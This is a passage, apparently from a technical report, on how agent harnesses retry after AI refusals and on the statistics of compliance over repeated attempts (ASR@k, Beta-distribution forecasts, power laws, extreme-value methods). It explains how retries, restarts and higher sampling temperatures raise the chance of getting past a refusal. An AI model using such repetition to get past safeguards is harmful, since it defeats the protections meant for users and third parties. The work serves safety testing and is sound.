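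The retry limit applies to each step separately. UK AISI explains that when an evaluator sets Inspect to treat refusals as errors, a test case fails only after the agent uses up its retries on consecutive refusals in one step. For deepagent, that means four refusals in a row. A 40-step task could therefore include 120 refusals, three at every step, and still finish. That is an extreme case, but a task with one or two refusals at several steps seems quite plausible, and it would also finish.

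The refusal-retry option covers only responses that carry a content-filter marker. In Inspect, Anthropic's classifier refusals get this marker, but refusals the model writes itself normally don't. A written refusal can still trigger react's message urging an idle model to proceed, even with refusal retries off, because a separate setting controls that message.

Inspect's scoring can also give an agent another try after a refusal. If the evaluator allows several submissions, Inspect scores each one and lets the agent continue after a wrong answer. The default is one submission, but UK AISI's example for hacking competitions allows three. If an agent submitted a refusal as its answer in that example, Inspect would treat it as a wrong guess and give the agent another turn.

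### Starting the whole run again

All of these limits apply within a single run of the agent. When the run fails and something restarts it, the counts reset to zero. Pydantic notes that its framework never restarts an agent by itself, but that when a developer's code does so, the new run gets fresh retry budgets and usage limits.

Code that restarts failed jobs is common, and it often belongs to a different team. Apache Airflow schedules data-processing jobs, and its documentation, *LLM Retry Policies*, includes an example task with five retries. The task queries a database, but an agent could run in its place. Suppose the landlord's agent did, with its retry budget of two, and the model refused three times. The agent would report a failure and Airflow would start it again, up to five times. That allows six runs of three attempts, or 18 in total, and the model could comply on any of them.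 Pydantic's example also has 18 requests, but only three of those could bring back an answer.

The outer program may be unable to detect that it is repeating a refused request. Pydantic's documentation shows that when a Pydantic AI agent runs out of output retries, the resulting error message reports that the agent exceeded the maximum number of retries. The message doesn't mention a refusal. A job scheduler can't distinguish this from any other failure, so restarting the job is a reasonable response. Airflow's policy lets a language model read the error and decide whether to retry, but that model can't recognise a refusal either if the message leaves it out.

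Evaluations can restart in the same way. Inspect can rerun a test case that ended in an error, and UK AISI notes that this feature treats refusals like any other error if the evaluator has set them to raise one. With deepagent's default and two reruns, the model could receive the same opening request 12 times. The evaluator may have turned on the error to make refusals stand out.

A restart also differs from a retry within the run because it repeats all the earlier steps. The agent may take another route and reach the sensitive request with different material in its context, or never reach it. If it sent an email before the refusal, it may send that email again. Resuming from the saved conversation avoids repeating those steps, although the new run still gets a full retry budget.

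Retry counts can reset without a restart. In the Strands Agents framework, *DefaultModelRetryStrategy* resets its count at every new turn and whenever the program switches to a different model. Anthropic recommends limiting retries per request rather than per turn or session, since an agent and its subagents may meet several refusals in one turn. This advice concerns retries on a different model, where it makes sense because one subagent shouldn't use up the retries available to the others. But a per-request limit doesn't cap the total number of retries, which can grow quickly when an agent splits one task into many small requests.

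### Other frameworks and actual use

Frameworks differ on whether to retry a refusal. ai-retry, an add-on for the popular Vercel AI SDK toolkit, has a category for successful responses "that still need retrying" and gives content filtering as an example. It mostly handles these responses by switching to another model. Two smaller projects don't retry filtered content. Loomflow classes a content-filter error as permanent, like a wrong password, and betalyra's *effect-uai-model-retry* lists filtered content among the failures it passes on without a retry. These rules cover refusals that arrive as labelled errors, so a validator could still reject a refusal that the model wrote itself.

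Strands Agents is more typical of a general framework. By default it retries only when the provider is limiting traffic or the network fails. But a developer's hook can request another try after any model call, so the default gives little idea of what a particular product does. Agno, another framework, moved its handling of provider errors from the agent to the model in December 2025 (*Model level retries improve reliability under provider rate limits*, 2025). The change should reduce wasted work, but Agno still retries at the agent level when a whole run fails, and retries of this kind could restart an agent after a refusal.

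How often any of this happens in production is unknown. Documentation shows what a framework permits and what it does by default, but the validators, hooks and job schedulers that matter most are usually in companies' private code. Developers who haven't noticed the problem won't have reported it, and companies that have noticed may not want to disclose that their agents comply if asked enough times.

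In *When the LLM Refuses*, the small vendor sm1ck reports that between 2% and 8% of model calls at HoneyChat, a companion chatbot with about 300 daily users, end in a refusal or a content-filter stop. sm1ck considers most of these refusals mistaken and promotes a chain of fallback models as the cure, so the post isn't a neutral source. A companion app probably also receives more borderline requests than an agent that sorts invoices. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only how often a system could retry, not how many systems do or how many of the refused requests were harmful.

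A team can test how its own harness handles refusals without sending any harmful requests. Pydantic's example of a filtered response replaces the real model with a stand-in that always returns the same refusal. A developer can connect a similar stand-in to the complete system, including the job scheduler, give the agent an ordinary task and count the calls. If the stand-in receives one call, the harness accepted the refusal. If it receives 18, the harness would have given a real model 17 more chances to change its answer after the first refusal. The test should include a short refusal, a long one and an empty filtered response, because a harness may accept one of these and retry another.

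## The chance of compliance within a given number of attempts

Replacing the model with a stand-in that always refuses shows how many attempts, k, a harness will make at one request. The chance that a real model complies at least once in k attempts depends on k and on p, its chance of complying on any one attempt.

Take a single request, and suppose that p stays the same and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the next. The model refuses any one attempt with probability 1 − p. It refuses all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case it complies at least once, so

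P(compliance within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the landlord's model writes the court notice 5% of the time, a harness that makes three attempts will get it 14% of the time.

| p | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 18 attempts | 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.9% | 16.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 18.5% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 59.0% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |

Inspect's deepagent makes up to four attempts at each step by default. The landlord's agent makes a total of 18 attempts if a job scheduler restarts it five times. Ninety attempts is slightly below Pydantic AI's limit of 100 for a hook that repeats a request.

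When the chance of compliance on each attempt (p) and the number of attempts (k) are both small, the chance that the model complies at least once is close to k times p, so each extra attempt adds almost p. Later attempts add less because they matter only when all the earlier ones have failed. Reaching at least a 50% chance takes 69 attempts if p is 1%, 14 if p is 5%, and four if p is 20%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 400 attempts at a p of 1% bring the chance to about 98%.

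### A measure of skill that becomes a measure of failure

AI researchers first used this kind of calculation to measure ability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote programs, and tested it on 164 programming problems. They ran each answer against unit tests, which are short checks that the code does what it should. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples passes. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. One problem had a per-sample chance of only 0.005, but 100 samples would still include a working program about 39% of the time.

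The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and see whether any passes, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number, n, and counted the c samples that passed. They then worked out how often a random choice of k samples from those n would contain no passing sample. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate for one problem is

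1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and pass@k is the average over all problems.

In Larsen's experiment, the model gave the copyrighted passage in full in three of 20 answers. There are 4,845 ways to choose four answers from 20, and 2,380 of those contain no complete passage, so the estimated chance of getting the passage within four attempts is 51%. The simple formula, with p = 3/20, gives 48%. Chen and colleagues prove that the counting method is right on average and show that the simple formula tends to come out low. The formula in effect draws the k attempts with replacement, so it can count the same refusal twice. The resulting underestimate makes a model look slightly weaker than it is on a coding benchmark, but in a safety test it makes a system look slightly safer than it is.

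Keeping the count c also lets a tester estimate success for every number of attempts up to n. The tester can then plot success against the number of repeated requests, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

ASR@k is calculated in the same way as pass@k, with harmful requests as the problems and compliance as the pass. A high score is therefore bad, and some sensible habits from capability testing become mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures work better for larger values of k, because varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100. An engineer who raises the temperature on retries to get more varied answers may be choosing the setting most likely to get past a refusal.

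*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents for business tasks, runs 507 tasks 20 times each and counts API errors as failed trials. That rule is fair to users, because a crashed run doesn't help them. If a safety test used the same rule, every timeout would count as a refusal, and the measured chance of compliance per attempt, p, would be too low.

Repeated sampling also needs a way to select a good answer. With 100 samples per problem, a further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when Chen and colleagues used unit tests to select the answer, but 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. Good unit tests take work to write, but the landlord's check for a subject line is enough to discard refusals and keep the court notice.

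### Once is different from every time

When an agent gets a customer's flight booking wrong, it doesn't help the customer that another try would have succeeded. For such cases, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, which is p^k for a task with success probability p. The paper tested customer service agents with simulated shoppers and airline passengers, and checked whether the database ended up in the right state. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts.

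Anthropic suggests using pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that need to be consistent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a high pass@k combined with a low pass^k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

A system that must always refuse something needs the stricter measure, which here is the chance that it refuses every attempt. If p is the chance that it complies on a single attempt, the chance of k refusals in a row is (1 − p)^k, or one minus the chance that it complies at least once. A model that refuses 95% of single attempts will refuse four in a row 81% of the time, but 18 in a row only 40% of the time. For it to refuse all 18 in 99% of cases, p would have to be below about one in 1,800.

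Some current models are consistent enough on some tasks that retries would make little difference. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. On the tasks labelled "C-stop", GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means it got each task right in all three attempts or in none. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the same tasks. These tasks tested analytical decisions rather than refusals of harmful requests, and three attempts would usually fail to reveal a per-attempt chance of compliance, p, of a few per cent, but the same comparison would be easy to make for refusals.

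Researchers who study attacks have also started to ask for consistency. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, object that the usual attack success rate counts a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works every time. Their alternative, Consistency for Attack Success, counts a prompt only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". When building a set of attacks, they send each prompt to the model k times and keep it only if the judge finds every response harmful. When scoring the finished set, they ask the judge for k verdicts on each prompt.

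When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts instead of one at the scoring stage, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from randomness in the judge and doesn't show that the attacked models comply only occasionally. The result is a good reason to distrust single verdicts, but it provides very little information about p.

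The distinction is sound. If p is 0.5, a prompt works at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time and works all ten times 0.1% of the time. Someone who publishes an attack and says it works should meet the stricter standard, but that standard is misleading for a harness with retries. A request with a p of 0.2 would pass a ten-out-of-ten filter about once in ten million tries, so a test set built with that filter would almost certainly leave it out. A harness that makes 18 attempts would get an answer to the same request 98% of the time.

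### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a tester sends the court notice request to the model 20 times and gets 20 refusals. The estimates of p and of the chance of compliance within four attempts are then both zero, but both could easily be wrong. If p were 5%, the model would still refuse all 20 requests 36% of the time.

It is more useful to ask how large p could be before a clean result became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

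upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 20 samples complies, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of compliance per attempt is 13.9%. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of samples, gives 15%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same limit, 0.1391, for an automated evaluator that made no false admissions among 20 components, and warns that this does not prove the evaluator never makes them.

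If the chance of compliance per attempt is 13.9%, the chance of at least one compliance in four attempts is 45%. A request that was refused in all 20 test samples could therefore still succeed nearly half the time in a harness that allows three retries. The 45% is an upper limit at 95% confidence, and the true figure may well be zero. For k attempts after n refused test samples, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(k/n), which depends only on the ratio of attempts to samples.

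| Refusals in a row in the test | Upper limit on p | Upper limit within 4 attempts | Upper limit within 18 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 21% | 66% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11% | 42% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

The first two rows describe common practice, and even the three samples that Larsen recommends barely limit p. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on the same set of about 90 prompts at a temperature of zero, using three samples per prompt and then 100. For every model, more prompts failed at least once in 100 samples than in three. Broadwater also finds that estimates stabilize after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That may be enough to compare models, but 50 clean samples are still consistent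 with a 66% chance of compliance within 18 attempts.

To keep the limit at 1%, a tester needs about 300 samples with no compliance for every attempt the harness can make, or about 5,400 for 18 attempts. Collecting that many for every request is impractical, so reducing the number of attempts may be easier.

Large benchmarks get their sample size from many different prompts, usually with one answer each. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%. Kaur argues that such results are worth having, and that laboratories should publish the limit instead of a bare zero. But this limit applies to the average over requests of that kind. Any single request has been refused only once, so the upper limit on its chance of compliance is still 95%.

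Reports don't always specify whether their counts are of prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. Those four cases are prompts, but the sampling produced 1,640 responses. If each of the four prompts had between one and five bad responses, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur asks evaluators to state the number of responses per prompt and to count events in the same unit as trials.

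All these limits also assume that the judge detects every compliant answer. If it caught only half of them and found none in 20 answers, p could still be as high as 28%, and the chance of compliance within four attempts as high as 73%.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that p, the chance of compliance on each attempt, stays the same. If p changes during the series, the chance that every attempt is refused is the product of the separate chances of refusal. Three attempts at 1% followed by one at 20%, perhaps because the harness changed a setting, give a 22% chance of compliance, compared with 3.9% if all four were at 1%. A p measured under one setting may also be wrong for another. Broadwater's failure rate for GPT-OSS-20B, which includes incoherent answers, fell from about 8% at a temperature of zero to 3% at 0.8. It is also unsafe to put an average p for many requests into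 the formula. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average doesn't show how the probabilities differ between tasks.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates the chance of compliance within k attempts when they tend to come out alike. For example, if a server saved its first answer and returned it every time, 18 attempts would be equivalent to one. Similarity between attempts also makes a clean test less reassuring than it looks. Broadwater treats independence as an approximation, because conditions on the server can affect several answers at once. For groups of related test prompts, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation within it. With a correlation of only 0.1, 20 samples in one group are equivalent to about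 seven independent ones. Kaur considers this a rough guide and advises against putting the reduced number into the exact formula for the limit. Attempts can also influence each other if the harness leaves earlier refusals in the conversation.

The formula assumes that the harness retries until the model complies or the attempts run out. Some harnesses stop sooner because they accept certain refusals. For example, a check for minimum length accepts long ones. If p is 5% and half of all refusals end the series, the chance of compliance within four attempts falls from 18.5% to 9%. Other harnesses continue after the model has complied, for instance because the court notice lacked a subject line. This doesn't change the chance of at least one compliant answer, but the model may write several.

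Stopping early also affects estimates of p from a harness's own records. A request that succeeds on the first attempt has a compliance rate of 100%. If p is 5% and the limit is four attempts, averaging the rates of many requests gives about 10%. Dividing the total number of compliant answers by the total number of attempts gives the correct 5%.

A tester can avoid most of these assumptions by treating each full series of attempts as one trial. Kaur recommends this for human attackers who adapt each prompt to the last reply, so a hundred such prompts count as one trial and a second trial has to start afresh. For a harness, the tester would send the request through the complete system 20 times and count the runs that end in compliance. If none do, the 13.9% limit applies directly to compliance within the harness's full number of attempts, however the attempts within a run affect each other.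 With four attempts per run, this takes 80 model calls. Eighty separate samples with no compliance would give the same limit for four attempts, but only if p were fixed and the attempts independent.

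## What changes when requests differ in how often they are refused

The calculation so far covers a single request with a single value of p. A real product receives many requests, and its model may comply with one half the time and with another almost never. Testers usually report an average across requests. Broadwater, for example, found that about 5.5% of answers at a temperature of zero, pooled across prompts, were unsafe or incoherent. We can't tell from this average, or from the refusal rate for Claude Opus 4.7, whether retries would change nothing or a great deal.

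Between those extremes, suppose p is 1% for half of the requests and 20% for the other half, an average of 10.5%. Over 18 attempts, the model complies at least once with 16.5% of the harder half and 98.2% of the easier half, or 57% overall. Putting the average into the single-request formula gives 86%. The formula assumes a 10.5% chance on every attempt, but after a few attempts the model has complied with most of the easier requests, so later attempts go mainly to requests with a 1% chance.

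If p varies across requests and the harness makes more than one attempt, using the average p in the formula always overstates how many requests will eventually succeed. This is because the chance of k refusals in a row, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so its average over many requests is greater than its value at the average p.

### A distribution in place of an average

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the variation in p with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between zero and one. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape. The density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and the average is α/(α + β). When α is below one, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, which means that the model refuses many of the requests almost every time. A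 large β makes high values of p rare.

With this distribution, the share of requests that the model refuses on all k attempts is exactly

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

and ASR@k is one minus this product. Feng and colleagues write it with the gamma function, Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole:

ASR@k = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)]

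In one of their simulations α is 0.4 and β is 4, so the average p is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%.

| Attempts | Requests with at least one success, Beta distribution | Same, if every request had the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 32% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 18 | 51% | 82% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |

The two columns are fairly close at four attempts, so the average may be acceptable for a harness that allows only a few retries, but it is badly misleading by 18 attempts.

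When k is large, the share still refused is approximately

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

which is 1.69 × k^(−0.4) in this example. A relationship of this form, with k raised to a fixed power, is called a power law. Here a tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the requests that had resisted until then. Getting at least one success on 95% of requests would take about 6,600 attempts, whereas the average-p formula puts it at 32.

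The approximation is poor for the small numbers of attempts that most harnesses make. At four attempts it gives 3% compliance, but the correct figure is 25%. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing k with k + β + (α − 1)/2, which is 7.7 for four attempts and gives the correct 25%. But three retries make only four attempts, so the exact product has four terms and one might as well multiply them out.

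The exponent α can matter more than the average success rate per attempt. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that adds text written by a trained model and one that randomly scrambles letters. Under one judge, their fitted distributions imply average success rates per attempt of about 27% for added text and 15% for scrambling. But scrambling was ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for added text. The α was 0.37 for scrambling and 0.16 for added text. (One passage in the paper associates a small α with faster growth, but the paper's formula and data show the opposite.) A ranking of systems by single answers may therefore reverse once a harness starts retrying.

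### What a refusal implies about the next attempt

When p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, varies between requests and is unknown for a given request, a refusal is evidence that p is low. If p is already known, a refusal does not change the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

The Beta distribution makes this easy to calculate. After r refusals and no compliance, the updated distribution for that request has the same α, and β rises by r. The expected chance of compliance on the next attempt is

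α / (α + β + r)

In the example, the chance that the next attempt succeeds starts at 9.1% and falls to 7.4% after one refusal, 5.4% after three, 2.8% after ten and 0.4% after a hundred. It falls because the requests still refused after repeated attempts are, as a group, harder than the original set. The p for each request stays the same, so the model hasn't become stricter.

Differences between requests also affect how to interpret a test in which every attempt was refused. Taken alone, 20 refusals in a row are compatible with a chance of compliance as high as 45% within four further attempts. This upper limit assumes nothing about other requests. If the request comes from a population like the one in the example, the expected chance is only 6%, which is an average over requests that have all been refused 20 times. Someone worried about one particularly dangerous request should use the upper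 limit. The average is more useful for estimating how often a product will comply overall, provided the assumed population matches the requests the product receives.

Feng and colleagues stress that α and β are specific to the requests, attack, model and judge used, and may change if the requests do. A harness that serves nurses and landlords doesn't receive the same mix of requests as a test set of plainly harmful ones. After a refusal in that harness, the next attempt may well have a much higher chance of compliance than it would in the test set.

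### Exponential curves that average to a power law

For a single request, each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt is refused by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. The average over many requests falls much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain this difference.

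The evidence comes from existing data on two tasks. In one, small open models attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, 159 harmful requests were sent repeatedly, with random changes to the wording, to models that included Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average failure rate over the whole set followed a power law.

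This happens because of the requests with very small p. After k attempts, the model has complied at least once with nearly every request whose p is well above 1/k, and with hardly any whose p is well below it. The share still refused is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k. After 100 attempts, the requests still refused are mostly those with p below 1%, and after 1,000 attempts, mostly those with p below 0.1%. If the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the share still refused falls in proportion to k^(−b), where b is α for the Beta distribution.

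Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b follows whenever the density of requests with success probability p per attempt behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so researchers who observe a lasting power law can infer something about requests that succeed too rarely to measure individually.

Llama 3 8B, the exception in the data, fits this account. It complied with all 159 requests within the sampling budget, so it had no large group of requests with p, the chance of compliance on each attempt, close to zero. Its success rate rose faster than any power law. On a graph of average success, a model with few such requests and a model with many would look similar for the first few attempts and then separate.

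### Predicting many attempts from a few

Forecasting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request by estimating p separately for each request, putting each estimate into the formula and averaging the results tends to give too low a figure, whereas using one average p gives too high a figure. For example, a request with a p of 0.2% will usually show no success in 100 attempts, so its estimated p is zero and the forecast assumes it will never succeed. Its actual chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

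Feng and colleagues instead choose the α and β that make the observed counts for all the requests most likely together. A request with no success in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that p is small, without being set to zero. They combine the fitted α with the success rate actually measured at n attempts per request:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

This is called the anchored estimator because it starts from a measured point and uses the distribution only to extend the curve. It no longer needs β, and it partly corrects for a Beta distribution that doesn't fit perfectly.

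To test the anchored estimator, the researchers combined three attacks, two target models and two judges, and sampled 10,000 attempts for each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The estimator used 100 of those attempts per request to predict ASR@1000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the request-by-request method. In the hardest case, the true figure was 88.6%, while the anchored estimator predicted 82.5% and the request-by-request method predicted 67.0%. The remaining errors were more often underestimates, which are more worrying than overestimates in a safety forecast because they understate the risk.

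Shorter-range forecasts need fewer attempts per request. For one combination of attack, model and judge, ten attempts per request were enough to predict ASR@50 to within 0.25 points. Feng and colleagues also calculate how best to divide a total of 10,000 attempts, and find that, for the α and β in the example above, about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests give the most precise estimate of α. A tester who wants to estimate the shape of the whole distribution should therefore spread attempts across many requests, although bounding p for a single request takes many attempts at that request.

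Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the same kind of distribution but divide the sampling budget unevenly among requests. Their procedure keeps sampling whichever request currently looks hardest and has had the fewest attempts. Learning whether an easy request has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 does little to help predict results after hundreds of attempts, because the request will have succeeded long before then in either case. In their simulations, the uneven procedure helped most when a few requests were much harder than the rest, and it never did noticeably worse than an even split.

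They also criticise the common practice of plotting success against attempts on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. The points come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. A curve can also follow one power law over the first few attempts and a slower one later, so a line fitted to the early part would miss the slower decline and the forecast would be too high.

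Kazdan and colleagues assume that p is fixed and that each attempt is a fresh draw, which excludes a harness that leaves earlier refusals in the conversation. Most attempts in Feng and colleagues' experiments used newly generated attack text, so their fitted values don't describe a harness that resends an unchanged request. The Beta distribution also fitted acceptably in only nine of their 12 combinations. Two failed the test and one was marginal, with signs of more requests at one or both extremes than a Beta distribution would produce.

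A Beta distribution also assigns zero probability to p being exactly zero, so it implies that every request will eventually succeed if retried enough times. That may be false where a fixed filter blocks certain requests every time. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of requests that can never succeed, so that ASR@k levels off at 1 − π. In a small test, such a request would be hard to distinguish from one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

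### Whether the power law lasts

Two further papers from 2026 dispute what happens after many attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the curve can change from a power law to an exponential. Their argument turns on the requests that the model refuses most reliably. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, a power law continues indefinitely. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of compliance, the share still refused behaves like

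C × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

where C and ν are constants and μ depends on that minimum. When the minimum is zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. Otherwise the exponential part takes over once k is well beyond 1/μ. With a minimum p of 10%, for example, fewer than 1% of requests could survive 44 attempts.

Halder and colleagues sent harmful requests with and without added attack text, drawing up to 128 answers to each at a temperature of 0.6. Without the attack text, success grew slowly with the number of answers drawn, in line with a power law. With longer attack text, it grew exponentially for several open models of between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smaller models, complied on about a tenth of attempts even with the requests it refused most reliably. An OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. They also derive both patterns from a theory of disordered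 magnets, but the formula above depends only on the assumption about the safest requests.

The unchanged requests are the closest match in these papers to the landlord's harness. Their results suggest that ordinary retries fall in the slow regime, where the model keeps refusing a certain group of requests.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both patterns. It models p as log-normal across requests, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with p extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does, so the share still refused falls ever more steeply on a logarithmic plot and never settles on one exponent. In an experiment with 400 harmful requests and random noise added to the input, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. At an exponent of 2, making ten times as many attempts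 reduces the number of requests still refused to 1% of what it was.

Biroli attributes the exponential stage to the finite size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the model has complied with all the others, the curve depends only on that request. The curve for a single request is always exponential. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets, the exponential stage began earlier in small subsets and later in large ones. If a true minimum p caused the exponential stage, adding requests shouldn't keep delaying it.

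This is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it isn't conclusive for the strong attacks Halder and colleagues used. Biroli calibrated the noise to produce a typical success rate of only 1% to 5%, and a minimum p of 10% is plausible under a strong attack. Repeating the strong attacks with several thousand different requests would be a fairer test.

Errors by the judge may also produce an exponential. If it wrongly flags 1% of refusals, every request has an apparent p of at least 1%, whatever the model does. In a blind human audit, only 14% of the answers flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The smaller of Biroli's two main models appeared to reach the exponential stage at around 100 attempts with the main judge, but hadn't reached it by 10,000 with the stricter one.

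The assumptions and their consequences can be compared directly:

| Requests with very low p | Share still refused after many attempts |
|---|---|
| Their number follows a power law near zero, as in a Beta distribution | Falls as k^(−α), with a fixed exponent |
| Some have a p of exactly zero | Levels off above zero |
| Every request has some minimum p | Eventually falls exponentially |
| The logarithm of p follows a bell curve | Falls at a rate that keeps increasing |

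Biroli's distribution gave better long-range forecasts than the Beta distribution. Fitted to the first 100 attempts and extended to 10,000, it was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2 in the share still refused. The Beta distribution was wrong by a factor of 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other. For the smaller model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. A harness that makes four or 18 attempts is well within the range where either distribution would work, and where the tester could measure the share directly. The choice matters more when an attacker can make thousands of attempts.

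Biroli also distinguishes repeated answers to one wording from answers to new wordings of the same request. Because p also varies between wordings, the convexity argument applies again. Sampling several answers to one randomly chosen wording is never more likely to produce a success than spreading the same number of answers over different wordings. The difference is small for a handful of answers, but over long series, curves measured with constantly changing wording probably overstate how often a harness succeeds by resending the same text.

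### From many attempts to many requests

When a harness makes many attempts at each request, such as 18, the result depends on the low end of the distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt produces a harmful answer. A provider with millions of users also has to deal with the volume of requests, because some may be unusually likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of those many requests is attempted only once, the result depends on the high end of the distribution.

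When each attempt uses a new random request, the average p is the correct number to use, as Feng and colleagues point out. In the example with an average of 9.1%, 100 attempts at one request produce at least one success 74% of the time, while one attempt at each of 100 random requests does so 99.99% of the time. But a small test may miss the requests that determine the average. If one request in 10,000 has a p of 50% and the rest have a p of zero, a test of 1,000 requests would contain none of the dangerous ones about 90% of the time.

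Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases before anyone has seen them. They estimate p for each test request, even where the model refused every time, and look at how the highest values grow as the test gets larger. From this they forecast three quantities:

- the highest p among all the requests in a deployment
- the share of requests whose p exceeds some threshold
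- the chance that at least one request produces the behaviour, with one answer each.

The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. It converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score is, these tend to lie on a straight line, which the forecast extends to rarer requests. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the top request's −log p by the same proportion. Suppose the top request in 100 has a p of 10^(−6) and the top one in 1,000 has a p of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the top request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the top one in 100,000.

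The main experiments used 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability that Claude models would give a particular harmful answer to each request. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 requests, based on 900 requests, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

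A simpler baseline underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Jones and colleagues call this baseline log-normal, but it treats the negative logarithm of p as log-normal, whereas in Biroli's account p itself is. The baseline's poor results also concern the highest values of p, so they aren't evidence against Biroli's forecasts about the lowest.

Measuring the chance of one exact answer takes only a single pass through the model, but it misses other harmful answers. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searching them for a keyword. In this test, the forecasts of the highest p were off by an average factor of about 1.5. They also applied the method to 100,000 sets of standing instructions for ordinary assistants and forecast how likely the model was to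 choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

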